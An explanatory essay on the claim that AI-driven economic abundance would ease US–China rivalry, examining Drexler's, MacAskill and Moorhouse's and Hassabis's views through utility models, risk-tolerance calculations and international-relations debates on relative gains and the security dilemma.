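# AI-driven abundance, great-power rivalry and the prospects for stronger global institutions

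## What is the claim that AI abundance would ease great-power rivalry?

AI-driven abundance is the very large rise in total output, to some multiple of today's, that would follow if artificial intelligence and robots did most research and production. Some writers argue that it would weaken one of the oldest motives for conflict between powerful states, the wish to take each other's resources, and so make deeper international institutions possible. The main proponents are Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, and the philosopher William MacAskill with his co-author Fin Moorhouse. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, holds a looser version of the view. Norman Angell's *The Great Illusion* (1910) made a related argument, that trade and credit tied industrial countries together so closely that conquest was no longer profitable.

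### States and what they compete over

Within a country, a court can settle a land dispute and the police can enforce the ruling, but no international body can force a strong government to comply if it refuses. Scholars of international relations call this condition anarchy, by which they mean the absence of a government above states, not necessarily disorder. A state that fears attack therefore relies on its own forces and its allies, and it can trust a rival's promise only as far as the rival has reasons to keep it.

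A great power is a state strong enough to shape the international order and to resist any other state. In the debate about AI, the term mostly means the United States and China. A treaty is an agreement between states that they accept as legally binding. An international organisation, such as the United Nations or the World Trade Organization, is a standing body that states set up by treaty, with its own staff and decision-making procedure. Such a body is stronger the more its rules change what states would otherwise have done, and it is also stronger if its members let it make decisions that bind states that voted against them.

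The stakes of a contest are how much more a state values winning than losing. A state's share is the fraction of total resources it holds, so its share can fall while the amount it holds rises. Suppose two countries hold 50 units each and the total then grows tenfold, to 1,000. A country whose share falls from 50% to 30% now has 300 units, six times what it had before.

A contest is zero-sum when whatever one side gains the other loses. Dividing any fixed total is zero-sum, however large the total. The argument from abundance is consistent with this, because it is about how much a state would care about the division.

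### The argument as a chain

The argument has five steps:

1. AI multiplies output, within a period short enough for governments to plan for.
2. The gains reach all the major powers, including those that did not build the leading AI systems.
3. A larger share then matters less to each of them, because even a modest share makes a country far richer than it is today.
4. Leaders see this early enough to act on it, before they have committed themselves to a struggle over shares.
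5. With less to fight over, states accept stronger common institutions.

The first four steps support the claim that abundance lowers the stakes. The last step is a separate claim, that lower stakes permit stronger institutions. Either claim could be false even if the other is true. The United States and Canada have very little to fight over but have never formed a common government. In 1972 the United States signed a treaty limiting missile defences with the Soviet Union, despite the many conflicts between them.

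### Who makes the claim

The first full statement of the claim came from Drexler (2018), in *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, a talk at an effective altruism conference in London. The title combines "utopia" with the economic term "Pareto-preferred", which describes an outcome that makes at least one party better off and none worse off. Drexler sought futures that nearly everyone would prefer to the present, and imagined resources growing a thousandfold. A party that then tried to grab almost everything would gain little over a reasonable share and would risk losing much more in a conflict. Drexler's example was the South China Sea, where China and its neighbours have rival claims. He argued that fighting over the resources there would look absurd once everyone expected great abundance.

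Much of Drexler's talk is about timing. He said that governments in 2018 could not seriously discuss explosive growth. He proposed starting from milder assumptions that officials would tolerate, such as very cheap solar power and wide automation, and working out policies that would also suit explosive growth. Experts could draft agreements in "track two" diplomacy, meaning unofficial talks whose participants cannot commit their governments. When events discredited the old assumptions, governments would have an alternative ready, and each would know that the others knew of it.

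Drexler (2024), in *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, an essay with the same title as the talk, states that prospects for abundance reshape incentives only if decision-makers understand them beforehand. Drexler adds in a note that they must face what is in effect one decision about a very large expansion, rather than a series of small ones. This requirement is demanding because, if output grows in annual steps, a government may judge each step against the year before, and the contest over that year's gains will look much like any other. Drexler also treats competition for resources as one of several causes of conflict, and concedes that the desire for power over others remains a problem.

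MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) discuss the idea briefly in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a long paper mostly about the dangers of very fast technical progress. Under the heading "Radical shared abundance", they suggest that decision-makers who knew such abundance was coming might care much more about increasing the total and much less about getting a slightly larger share. In a note, they apply this to the United States and China, which one might by default expect to compete and perhaps sabotage each other. But if cooperation is what gets the world safely to abundance, they write, a smaller share of the result could be more than either country should expect from winning.

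The argument in MacAskill and Moorhouse's note differs from Drexler's, which relies on extra resources being worth less and less to a state that already has plenty. Their reasoning works even for a state that values every unit equally, provided that a struggle would shrink the total. Suppose, with invented figures, that cooperation would make the world economy 100 times its current size and give a state 40% of it, or 40 times today's world output. If a struggle would leave an economy only 20 times today's, with even odds of winning all of it or getting nothing, the expected gain from fighting is 10 times today's output, and cooperation is clearly better. If the struggle would do no damage, the expected gain is 50 times today's output, and a state that values every unit equally will fight. Much therefore depends on whether a race would endanger the abundance or merely decide who owns it. A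 government confident of winning a race that did no damage would have reason to hold back only if Drexler's argument applied to it.

MacAskill and Moorhouse do not think the wealth is certain to be shared. They note that it could end up in a few hands, and that regulation could limit the total amount.

Hassabis's statements are less systematic, but they come from someone building the technology. In a TIME interview, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AGI and AI in the Military* (Perrigo, 2025), he described "radical abundance" in physical terms. AI would help to solve fusion, better batteries or superconductors, and energy would then cost almost nothing. Cheap energy would make fresh water plentiful through desalination. It would also make rocket fuel cheap, opening the way to asteroid mining, though the infrastructure for mining would take decades. Hassabis said that a world of limited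 resources ultimately becomes zero-sum, and that this is a major source of conflict, if not the only one. Asked about inequality, he granted that people would probably still want power and that politics would have to deal with it.

Hassabis later made a bolder version of the claim in a conversation at Stanford that McDowell (2026) published in June. He said that if the technology goes right, humanity will live in a non-zero-sum world for the first time. He also said that the benefits must not go to just a few companies or nations.

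Hassabis has been much gloomier about international agreement. Axios' *Google's Hassabis warns of AI race's hazards* reports an interview at the AI summit in Paris in February 2025, where the United States and Britain refused to sign the joint statement on AI safety. Hassabis said that rules for AI have to be international, but added, "It seems to be very difficult for the world to do", and said the record on climate was a bad sign. Two months later, when Perrigo asked what kept him up at night, Hassabis named international standards and cooperation. In July 2026, Hassabis's *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* still described a commercial and geopolitical race, and proposed an American standards body as a starting point for shared international standards.

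### How the claim treats institutions

None of these writers gives a worked-out case for the fifth step, from lower stakes to stronger institutions. Drexler wants draft agreements and purely defensive military systems, and describes the goal as many compatible policies rather than a single pattern for the whole world. MacAskill and Moorhouse say explosive growth may make global government more likely in two ways. One country or coalition could become stronger than all the rest combined, or the major powers could agree to stronger global governance because they need to manage the speed of change and prevent races between countries. Neither route depends on the powers having less to fight over, and in the second they cooperate because the situation is dangerous.

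Technology might also strengthen agreements directly. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) raises the possibility that scarcity will largely disappear as a source of conflict. It also suggests that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly all the cognitive work people do, could help monitor arms control and allow countries to make binding commitments. If treaties became stronger for those reasons, abundance would have contributed little. Critics also dispute the premise about scarcity. One of them, the philosopher Jens Jørund Tyssedal, argues in his forthcoming article "The mirage of abundance" that AI cannot end scarcity.

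Hassabis wants international standards in place before AGI arrives, as a way to reach abundance safely. This reverses the order of the chain, in which abundance comes first and institutions follow. If rivals can't agree until they are rich, and can't safely become rich until they agree, they are stuck unless the expectation of wealth changes their behaviour in advance. That is why the fourth step, about foresight, is so important in Drexler's version and in MacAskill and Moorhouse's.

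### How much abundance

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to produce a century of technological progress in less than ten years. Human research effort worldwide grows by less than 5% a year. They estimated in March 2025 that the cognitive work AI systems can do was growing more than 500 times as fast as human cognitive work, because of larger training runs, more efficient algorithms and more computing power to run the finished models. This growth hardly affects total research effort while AI does only a small part of it, but once AI's contribution rivals that of human researchers, the total begins to grow at roughly AI's pace. They expect faster progress in mathematics than in drug development, where experiments are slow.

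Over the past century, they say, technological progress raised average incomes by about 1% a year. Over a hundred years, that rate multiplies income by about 2.7, which is why they say a century of progress would more than double average incomes. They do not say that this would happen within the decade, because new technology takes time to spread through an economy.

Drexler's thousandfold increase in output is an assumption chosen to illustrate the logic, and it is far larger than a 2.7-fold increase. Drexler's 2024 essay puts typical world growth at about 3.5% a year, and at that rate a thousandfold increase takes some 200 years. Reaching it in ten years would require output to double every year. A 2.7-fold increase in ten years would take growth of about 10.5% a year, which is extraordinary for the whole world but not unheard of for a single country. Drexler accepts that a 50% rise would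 leave strong incentives to grab a larger share, and a 2.7-fold increase is much closer to that than to a thousandfold one. MacAskill and Moorhouse's century of progress is therefore not enough by itself to support Drexler's conclusion. The rest would have to come from what they call an industrial explosion, in which AI and robots supply the labour as well as the ideas. They think this could raise incomes dramatically further, with perhaps thousands of AI and robot assistants per person, but they don't estimate how many times higher incomes would be.

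Growth on either scale would be far faster than long-run US growth, which MacAskill and Moorhouse put at around 3% a year from 1950 to 2020. At that rate, an economy doubles in a little over 23 years.

The argument is about what rival states would do if output multiplied and they could see it coming. Because it is conditional, the historical record does not refute it. At Stanford, Hassabis complained that economists keep asking where AI's effect on GDP is when they should be planning for something ten times the size of the Industrial Revolution. But a finance ministry in Washington or Beijing would ask the same question. While growth stays near its usual pace, a government has little reason to think its share of the world's resources will soon matter less.

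## Why would a much larger economy make rivals less willing to fight over shares?

The third step of the chain, that a larger share matters less once the total is very large, comes from a small model that Drexler presented in the 2018 talk and refined in the 2024 essay. Two states divide a stock of resources, and each compares a fair share with taking nearly everything. The result depends on how quickly extra resources lose value as a state gets richer and what a conflict would destroy.

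### Drexler's model

Suppose two rivals, A and B, each hold 0.5 of a total of 1. While the total is fixed, the contest is zero-sum. If the total grows to 1.5 and A takes 90% of it, A has 1.35 and B has 0.15, less than a third of what B started with. If A instead takes only the growth, A has 1.0 and B still has 0.5. Growth has made some Pareto improvements possible, but not many, because one party ends up poorer than today unless A's share stays between one third and two thirds.

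If A and B start with half a unit each and the total grows to 1,000, A's share can be anything from 0.05% to 99.95% without leaving either party worse off. Even if A takes 90%, B gets 100 units, 200 times what it had. In the talk *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, Drexler points out that this much growth reverses which of two greedy strategies is worse for B. With 50% growth, B does worse if A takes 90% of the total than if A takes all the gains, but with thousandfold growth, B does far better if A takes 90%.

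Drexler then replaces quantities of resources with their value to the holder. As an illustration, he uses the natural logarithm of the quantity held, U = ln(Q), where U is utility and Q is quantity. Each doubling of Q adds the same amount of utility, about 0.69, so going from 1 unit to 2 is worth as much as going from 500 to 1,000.

On this measure, the difference between getting 90% and 50% of a new total K is ln(0.9K) − ln(0.5K), which equals ln(1.8), or about 0.59. This difference does not depend on K, so the stakes of the division stay the same as the economy grows, but they become smaller relative to the value of the growth. When K is 1.5, a party that accepts half gains 0.41 over its present position, which is less than the further 0.59 it could get by taking 90%. When K is 1,000, a party that accepts half gains 6.9, and the further 0.59 is less than a tenth of that.

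### How much risk would a state run?

Because greed risks conflict, Drexler expects a sensible party to aim at a division the others find reasonably fair. Drexler gives no figure for the risk, but a short calculation supplies one. Suppose a state can accept half of the new total or try for 90%. If it tries, there is a probability q of a conflict that leaves it with x, and otherwise it gets its 90%. The two options are equally good when

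ln(0.5K) = (1 − q) ln(0.9K) + q ln(x)

Solving for q gives the highest risk of conflict worth running:

q = ln(1.8) / ln(0.9K / x)

If x is 0.5, a state that ends up in conflict keeps what it has today and loses only the growth. Trying for a 90% share is then worthwhile if the risk of conflict is below about 59% when K is 1.5, but only if it is below about 8% when K is 1,000.

Other assumptions about utility give very different limits. Economists describe these assumptions with a number called relative risk aversion, which measures how fast an extra unit loses value as holdings grow. At 0, utility is linear and an extra unit is always worth the same. At 1, utility is logarithmic and an extra unit is worth half as much each time holdings double. At 2, utility is U = −1/Q and an extra unit is worth a quarter as much after each doubling. The table gives the highest tolerable risk of conflict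 in each case, again with x at 0.5.

| New total (K) | Linear utility | Logarithmic utility | Relative risk aversion of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 71% | 59% | 47% |
| 2.7 | 56% | 37% | 21% |
| 10 | 47% | 20% | 5% |
| 100 | 45% | 11% | 0.4% |
| 1,000 | 44% | 8% | 0.04% |

Abundance hardly changes the highest risk that a state with linear utility would accept in the attempt. That limit never falls below four ninths, or about 44%, however large the economy becomes. When K is 1,000, a risk of one in 2,250 would be enough to deter a state with a relative risk aversion of 2. When K is 2.7, which corresponds to a century of technological progress at the past rate, the limit is still substantial in all three columns.

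There is a good deal of evidence on which column is realistic for individual people. *Relative Risk Aversion* (Elminejad, Havranek and Irsova, 2025) collects 1,021 estimates from 92 studies of how people spread their consumption over time. After correcting for journals' tendency to publish larger estimates, it reports a mean relative risk aversion of about 1 in economics and between 2 and 7 in finance. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite US federal guidelines for cost-benefit analysis, which use 1.4. At that value, the limit for thousandfold growth is 1.4%. If states weighed resources as people do, Drexler's logarithmic assumption would be on the cautious side.

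### What a conflict would have to destroy

Every figure in the table depends on x staying at 0.5 while K grows, so a conflict destroys a larger fraction of the economy the larger it would have been. A conflict might instead destroy a fixed fraction of the enlarged economy and leave the state with 0.05K, a tenth of what it would have had by accepting half. With logarithmic utility, the highest tolerable risk would then be ln(1.8) / ln(18), or about 20%, whatever K is. The limit would also be independent of K for linear utility, at about 47%, and for a relative risk aversion of 2, at about 5%.

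The prospect of a much larger economy deters rivals from fighting over shares only if a conflict would forfeit the expansion itself. A nuclear war might do that, as might a sabotage campaign that kept both sides from building advanced AI, or a race so hurried that people lost control of the systems. A war that began after the growth was under way might not, because the fast growth that makes the expansion large also makes material damage quicker to repair. An economy that doubled every year and lost 95% of its capacity could recover in a little over four years, if the technology and enough people to direct it survived.

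A war between nuclear powers might leave a state with 0.05, a tenth of what it holds now, whether or not the economy had been about to grow. In that case, the highest tolerable risk is already down at 20% with no growth, and thousandfold growth lowers it to 6%. Growth adds real restraint, but most of the restraint comes from the war's destructiveness, which already gives the United States and China a reason to avoid war.

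Economists who study civil war ran into the same problem when they asked why poor countries have more of it. *Civil War* (Blattman and Miguel, 2009), a review of that research, describes the standard "contest model", in which two sides divide their effort between producing and fighting, and the winner takes the other's output. If the sides have G1 and G2 weapons, side 1 wins with probability G1^m / (G1^m + G2^m), where m measures how decisive weapons are. In the simplest version, m is 1, neither side is averse to risk, and each spends a quarter of the prize's value on weapons. If the prize grows a thousandfold, so does the spending. But wealth also makes peaceful work more rewarding, and the review cites a result by the political scientist James Fearon that the two effects can cancel exactly. *Conflict and Development* (Esteban and Ray, 2016) likewise explains that people in a poor society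 lose less by fighting but also have less to seize.

Esteban and Ray argue that the effect of growth on conflict depends on which part of the economy grows. When growth raises wages, people give up more income to fight, while growth that goes mainly to the owners of capital enlarges the prize for winning. They illustrate this with a study of Colombia by Oeindrila Dube and Juan Vargas. Coffee growing needs many workers, and when the price of coffee fell by 68% between 1997 and 2003, guerrilla attacks rose by 18% in the average coffee district relative to districts without coffee. Oil needs few workers, and a 137% rise in its price between 1998 and 2005 led to 14% more paramilitary attacks in the average oil district. An economy in which AI and robots did most of the work would be more like the oil industry than coffee growing. The comparison is limited, though, because great powers do not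 decide whether to go to war based on what recruits could earn as civilians.

The risk of war also depends on when the losses from fighting and the gains from victory arrive. *Economic shocks and civil war* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2009) presents a formal model in which the small income lost by fighting doesn't explain why poor countries have more civil wars, but does explain why wars follow sudden falls in income. A bad year reduces what people lose by fighting now but leaves the long-run value of victory much the same. A boom that both rivals expect could have a similar effect. If the growth will arrive whoever wins, fighting beforehand sacrifices part of today's small output for a chance to win tomorrow's large one. However, one prediction of this line of work, according to Blattman and Miguel, is that expected growth lowers the risk of war today. In Drexler's model, that holds if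 the war would endanger the growth.

MacAskill and Moorhouse's argument for accepting a smaller share of a total reached safely depends on the same condition. Suppose a race ends in disaster with probability d, leaving everyone with nothing, and that a state would otherwise win the whole economy, K, with probability p. A state with linear utility does better to accept a certain share s whenever s is greater than p(1 − d). K cancels out of the comparison, so a larger economy doesn't give such a state more reason to share. If two such rivals are evenly matched and the chance of disaster is 20%, each does better with any certain share above 40% than by racing.

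### When both sides do the arithmetic

The calculations so far treat the risk of conflict as given, but it depends on whether the rival resists. Drexler assumes that it will. That is reasonable when K is 1.5, because a rival that gives way to a 90% grab keeps 0.15 units, while one that fights keeps 0.5. When K is 1,000, a rival that gives way has 100 units, while one that fights still has 0.5. Abundance therefore gives the rival a strong reason to accept a small share, and a state that knows this has less to fear from being greedy.

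At K = 1.5, the two sides face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by grabbing, no matter what the other does, yet both end up worse off than if both had held back. Once K passes 5, the game becomes chicken, in which the worst result for each side is that neither gives way. Chicken has two stable outcomes, and in each one side takes 90% and the other accepts 10%. There is no war and both sides are very rich, but the split is not the roughly fair one that Drexler expects.

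If neither side knows which of them will back down, both may grab at once. With logarithmic utility and K at 1,000, each side grabs about 10% of the time in equilibrium, so they collide about 1% of the time, compared with about 21% when K is 10. This supports Drexler's view that a very large expansion would make conflict unlikely, but gives much less support to the view that it would lead to fair shares.

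Researchers disagree about whether the AI arms race is a prisoner's dilemma or a trust dilemma. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats it as a prisoner's dilemma and models each state's security as its own AI capability minus some multiple of its rival's. If both capabilities grow a thousandfold, so does the gap between them, and a state that cares about the gap has no reason to relax. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) describes an opposing view, held by Katzke and Futerman and by Young, that the race is a trust dilemma, in which each side would hold back if it were confident that the other would too.

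*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* models two states that either race towards superintelligence or pause, and finds the levels of cost at which each combination of strategies serves their own interests. One possible outcome is a "safe loss", in which a state loses to its rival but remains safe. That outcome matters in Drexler's setting too. Suppose K is 1,000, utility is logarithmic, and a race by one side alone has more than an 8% chance of ruining the expansion. Holding back is then the better choice whatever the rival does, as long as the loser still gets its 10%. If a state expected losing to leave it with less than a conflict would, it would race whenever it thought its rival was racing, and the two would be in a trust dilemma.

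### One large decision or many small ones

Drexler concedes in a note to the essay *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* that logarithmic utility does not describe people well over such a range. For someone who receives 100,000 dollars a year, the formula gives the same value to doubling that income as to receiving 200 million dollars instead of 100 million, but most people would care far more about the first. Drexler replies that people value outcomes from their situation when they choose. Leaders choosing today would find 500 units and 900 units almost equally good, as someone on an ordinary salary might see little difference between 100 million and 200 million dollars. In effect, risk aversion rises at very large multiples, and the highest tolerable risk falls below 8%.

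This reply helps the argument only if leaders face the expansion as a single choice, as Drexler requires. A thousandfold increase is about ten doublings. If leaders treat each doubling as a separate contest, and a conflict forfeits only that doubling, then K is 2 each time and the highest tolerable risk is about 46%. The rivals would then face ten contests with a limit of 46% each, instead of Drexler's single contest with a limit of 8%.

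The faster the economy grows, the closer the world comes to facing a single decision. MacAskill and Moorhouse indicate how fast growth could be at its peak by comparing industrial growth with that of living things, including duckweed, a floating plant that can double its mass in less than 48 hours. They do not confidently predict that an economy would match that rate. A thousandfold expansion within one leader's term of office would fit Drexler's model far better than the same expansion spread over a century.

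The effect of a larger economy may also depend on the starting point from which governments judge gains and losses. *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion* (Brown, Imai and colleagues, 2024) combined 607 estimates from 150 articles and found that people give a loss nearly twice the weight of an equal gain, with a mean ratio of 1.955. If governments measure from what they hold now, this supports Drexler's argument, because a tenth of an economy a thousand times larger would still be a huge gain and only a disastrous conflict would bring a loss. But a government that had come to count on half of that future economy, or 500 units, would see 100 units as a loss of 400. Loss aversion would then make it more determined to resist a small share, even one that made it 200 times richer than today.

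### Whose preferences count?

A state may not have a utility function in the way a person does. O'Neill (1998), in *Risk Aversion in International Relations Theory*, argues that calling a state risk-averse in the economist's sense is meaningful only if its goal lies on a scale where equal steps represent equal amounts. Money and territory have such scales, but most international decisions involve a mix of aims with no such scale. Even where one exists, the choice of scale can change the answer. O'Neill gives the example of an investor whose decision looks risk-seeking when measured by interest rates but risk-averse when measured by final wealth. Likewise, a government that wants output for the influence it brings could look risk-averse about output but risk-seeking about influence.

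O'Neill also offers a definition that needs no such scale. Given two goods, such as a car and a boat, someone is risk-averse if they would rather be sure of getting exactly one of them, at random, than have an even chance of getting both or neither. If the goods are prosperity and primacy over rivals, this definition is closer to what the argument from abundance has to show, which is that a state cares less about primacy once it has prosperity. Some states might be like that, but others might want primacy more once they were rich enough to use it, and abundance would then make them more tempted to fight for it. A curve for resources alone can't show which kind of state the United States or China would be.

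Another difficulty is that the calculations above use a single curve to represent both how little a state needs extra resources and how much it dislikes gambling. Stefansson and Bradley (2019), in *What is risk aversion?*, discuss the objection that this standard treatment conflates two attitudes. A leader could think 900 units barely better than 500 and still be drawn to the gamble.

The people who decide whether to fight may gain and lose differently from their country. Jackson and Morelli (2007), in *Political Bias and War*, call a leader politically biased if the leader's balance of risk and reward from a war differs from the country's. Without such bias, and if states can enforce their agreements, there is always some payment from one side to the other that both prefer to war. If the bias is strong enough, there may be no such payment. If we add such bias to Drexler's model, with K at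 1,000, a leader who enjoyed the whole benefit of a successful grab but bore only a fifth of the loss from a conflict would accept a risk of up to 30%, compared with 8% for the country as a whole. Members of an elite who owned the leading AI companies and expected to be safe in a war could be in that position.

Leaders also want to stay in office. *Risky but Rational* (Goemans and Fey, 2008) models leaders who need to keep the support of part of their "selectorate", the people with a say in who rules. Those people respond to how an international conflict turns out, so leaders' attitudes to risk come from the political system rather than their characters. A leader who expects to be thrown out after a modest settlement has a reason to gamble on victory. It isn't obvious that making the country richer would remove this reason, since the leader would still lose office after such a settlement.

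A much larger economy may also make the public less willing to fight over shares. Drexler expects a great expansion to reduce disputes about fairness, because many different divisions would leave everyone much better off. However, *Fairness and Foreign Rhetoric Push Leaders Toward War*, a summary of research by Matthew Gottfried and Robert Trager, reports that publics favour equitable divisions and that an unfair share makes leaders more willing to risk war. A public could therefore reject an offer of 10% as unfair even if it would make the country far richer.

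### Wants that can be met and goods that many can use

Drexler has two further reasons to expect less conflict, and neither depends on the exact shape of the utility curve. One is that some wants can be fully met. Once people have enough food or heating, more is worth almost nothing to them, so the value of extra resources falls faster than a logarithm implies. If 100 units covered everything a state wanted, it would be indifferent between 500 and 900 and would have no reason to risk conflict over the difference. This is more plausible for households than for governments, which can nearly always find a use for more weapons or computing power, and which also compete for rank, which stays scarce however much output grows.

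The other reason is that some goods are non-rivalrous, meaning that one person can use them without leaving less for anyone else. Drug formulas and software are examples. A model that divides everything into shares leaves such goods out. Suppose K is 1,000 and half of its value comes from goods that both sides can use in full. A state that accepts half of the remainder then has 750 units, and one that takes 90% of the remainder has 950. With logarithmic utility, the difference in utility between these outcomes falls from 0.59 to 0.24, and the highest tolerable risk falls from 8% to about 3%.

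That calculation holds only if both sides have access. A government can keep a drug formula secret or ban the export of a trained AI model, even though copying either would cost very little. The rival then has to do without the good or find a way to get it, so the two sides again have a reason to compete over half of the new economy's value.

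## What would very rich states still compete for?

The United States and China could both become a thousand times richer without changing which of them is militarily stronger. Security, rank and control over others depend on what a state has compared with its rivals, so growth can't make them plentiful as it can food or energy. A state that cares mainly about these things has little reason to compete less as output rises.

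### Positional goods

The economist Fred Hirsch called such things positional goods in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976). Industry can make more refrigerators but not more houses with the best view in town. A university degree helps someone get a good job partly because other applicants lack one. Once most applicants have degrees, employers ask for something more. Hirsch compared the result to a crowd in which everyone stands on tiptoe and nobody sees any better.

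He also argued that growth makes this competition fiercer. As people satisfy their material wants, they spend more of their income on positional goods, whose supply stays the same. States might do likewise. Suppose two equal states each divide their output between arms and everything else, and each wants to maximise

U = u(R − a) + 0.2 × a / (a + b)

where R is its output, a is its own spending on arms, b is its rival's, and u is the value of what it has left for other uses. The weight of 0.2 on its share of all arms is invented. With R at 1, it leads each state to spend just under 5% of output on arms, whether u is logarithmic or has a relative risk aversion of 2.

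If output grows to 1,000 times today's level, each state still spends just under 5% of it on arms with logarithmic utility, but about 87% with a relative risk aversion of 2. Neither gains superiority, because the other spends just as much. In Drexler's resource model, the faster extra output loses its value, the less willing a state is to risk a conflict over shares. Here the same loss of value leads a state to spend most of its output on arms, because spending more on anything else would add little value. Even then, both states would have nearly 140 times as much as today for other purposes, so there would be abundance alongside an enormous arms race.

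This result assumes that superiority keeps its value as countries get richer. In *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, Drexler grants that concern for relative status limits how far abundance can align rivals' goals, but thinks great wealth would soften this concern, since everyone could live well even if some were much richer than others. He has no similar answer for the desire for power over others, which he treats as part of the problem of security between unequal states.

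### The relative-gains debate

In the late 1980s and early 1990s, scholars of international relations argued about whether states care more about their own gains or about how those gains compare with a rival's. Realists, who think states are forced to compete for security because no world government protects them, stressed the comparison. Neoliberal institutionalists, who think international institutions help states cooperate, put more weight on each state's own gains.

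In *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (1988), the realist Joseph Grieco argued that states care about relative gains. He called them "defensive positionalists", meaning that they try above all to stop others from improving their relative strength. Such a state may turn down a profitable agreement if it expects its partner to profit more. Grieco wrote a state's utility as U = V − k(W − V), where V is its own payoff, W is its partner's, and k, which is always above zero, measures how much the gap matters to it.

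Put more simply, the state accepts a deal when x − ry is positive, where x is its own gain, y is its rival's and r = k / (1 + k). If k is 4, r is 0.8, and the state refuses a deal that gives it 40 and its rival 60, because 40 − 0.8 × 60 = −8. It also refuses if both gains are a thousand times larger, because the deal is then worth −8,000. Two rivals with an r of 0.8 can agree only on a division that gives each between 44% and 56% of the gains, however large the gains are. In Drexler's model, by contrast, almost any division of a thousandfold expansion leaves both sides richer than today.

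Lieshout (1992), in *Neo-institutional realism*, found problems with both Grieco's rule and his formula. A state's choice depends on what happens without the deal. It might hate to see an ally gain more from an alliance, but will join anyway if the alternative is destruction by a common enemy. Lieshout also showed that the formula is more permissive than the rule Grieco stated in words. If a state expects 25 and its partner 60, it should refuse under the rule, but with k at 0.7 the formula gives 25 − 0.7 × 35 = 0.5, which is positive, so the state accepts.

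For very large gains, the formula implies preferences that few governments can have. Suppose each country now has 100 units and the alternative to a deal is a war that ruins both. With r at 0.8, a state values mutual ruin at −100 + 80 = −20, so it prefers the original deal, which it values at −8. But it would rather have mutual ruin than the enlarged deal, which it values at −8,000 even though that deal would give it 40,000 units.

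The trouble comes from measuring the rival's lead as an absolute gap. A state might instead care about the ratio between the two sides, as in the standard contest model of fighting, where the odds of victory depend on the ratio of weapons. If x and y now stand for the two sides' holdings as multiples of what they have today, its utility could be

ln(x) − r ln(y) = (1 − r) ln(x) + r ln(x / y)

The first term on the right is the state's own prosperity and the second is its relative strength. Growth raises only the first, so enough prosperity can make up for some loss of position. With r at 0.8, a state would insist on about 48% of an economy that had grown by half, but would accept 19% of one that had grown a thousandfold. Abundance therefore helps if states measure relative strength as a ratio and also care about prosperity for its own sake. It doesn't help if r is 1, or if states measure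 security by the absolute gap, as *Some Simple Economics of AGI* does for AI capabilities.

### What changes with only two great powers

In *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* (1991), Duncan Snidal replied to Grieco that relative gains impede cooperation between two states but matter much less as the number of states grows. A state that refuses a deal because its partner would gain slightly more also forgoes a gain relative to every other state. Suppose the state compares its gain with the average gain of its rivals, and a third state gets nothing from the 40–60 deal. The rivals' average is then 30, so the deal is worth 40 − 0.8 × 30 = 16, and the state accepts.

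This reply is least helpful for a contest between the United States and China. If they are the only states able to build the most advanced AI, or to threaten each other with it, neither falls behind a third power by refusing a deal, and Snidal's result for two states applies. If there were other strong AI powers, the two would have more to lose by refusing, but any agreement would also involve more parties.

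Snidal also found that relative gains matter much less when the underlying game isn't already a prisoner's dilemma, but they can still matter in Drexler's game, which turns into chicken once the economy has grown more than fivefold. In chicken, a state gives way because 10% of a huge economy is more than it would keep after a conflict. But if the state subtracts r times its rival's gain from its own, any r between one ninth and 1 makes giving way worse than fighting, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma again, however large the economy.

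In *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (Grieco, Powell and Snidal 1993), Grieco objected that Snidal's assumptions avoided the realist argument instead of confronting it. Snidal replied with a further proof that relative-gains concerns hinder cooperation less as the number of states grows, even without the disputed assumptions. A later research project listed in CORDIS, the European Union's database of funded research, argued that Snidal's claims fail for public goods shared among many states.

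Robert Powell disagreed with both sides. In *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* (1991), he argued that states care about relative gains because of the constraints they face, not because of their preferences. In his model, a state worries about its partner's larger gain if the partner could use it to attack successfully with few losses. If the losses from fighting would outweigh the benefits, the partner can't use its advantage, and even states that don't trust each other at all can accept unequal deals. As the blog post *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024) puts it, both sides mistook an effect for a cause, since how much a state cares about relative gains itself needs explaining. Grieco replied that Powell's model was constructive but left out other important sources of the concern.

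If Powell is right, r depends on military conditions rather than on a fixed national character. Nuclear weapons already make an attack by the United States or China on the other extremely damaging to the attacker, which should keep r low. It would rise if AI let one of them find and destroy the other's nuclear forces, or disable its command systems, before the other could retaliate. The effect of abundance on rivalry would therefore depend more on which weapons states could buy with their output than on how much that output grew.

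### Attack, defence and the security dilemma

In a security dilemma, a state that builds weapons only to protect itself can still frighten its neighbours, who arm in response and make the first state less safe. Robert Jervis argued in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) that the dilemma's severity depends on whether attack or defence has the advantage and whether others can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones.

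| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Offensive and defensive weapons look alike** | The most dangerous case: a state can protect itself only by threatening others, and it gains by striking first | Arming still alarms others, but states can be secure at the same time |
| **Offensive and defensive weapons look different** | Aggressors have an opening, but their choice of weapons gives others a warning | The safest case: peaceful states can protect themselves and show that they are peaceful |

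Growth alone changes neither variable. If both sides multiply their forces by a thousand, attack keeps whatever advantage it had over defense, and a missile that could be used for both still can be.

Not every shift towards defence makes states better off. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* (Bressler, Trager and Dafoe, 2024) models two states that choose how much to arm and whether to attack. In the model, states do best when defence has a very strong advantage, because a few arms are enough to deter an attack. They do worst when attacker and defender are evenly matched, because extra arms then add most to the chance of winning, so both sides spend heavily, and any war is long and destructive. When attack has a very strong advantage, war is likely but tends to be short. A shift from strong attack to strong defence could therefore make a rivalry worse before making it better.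 The comparison is less useful for nuclear powers, since a short war between them could still be catastrophic.

Governments are also poor judges of whether the attacker or the defender has the advantage. Bressler and his co-authors note that governments have often overrated attack, and their examples include the Austro-Hungarian invasion of Serbia in 1914, the German invasion of the Soviet Union in 1941 and the Iraqi invasion of Iran in 1980. In each case the attacker expected to win quickly, but the war lasted for years.

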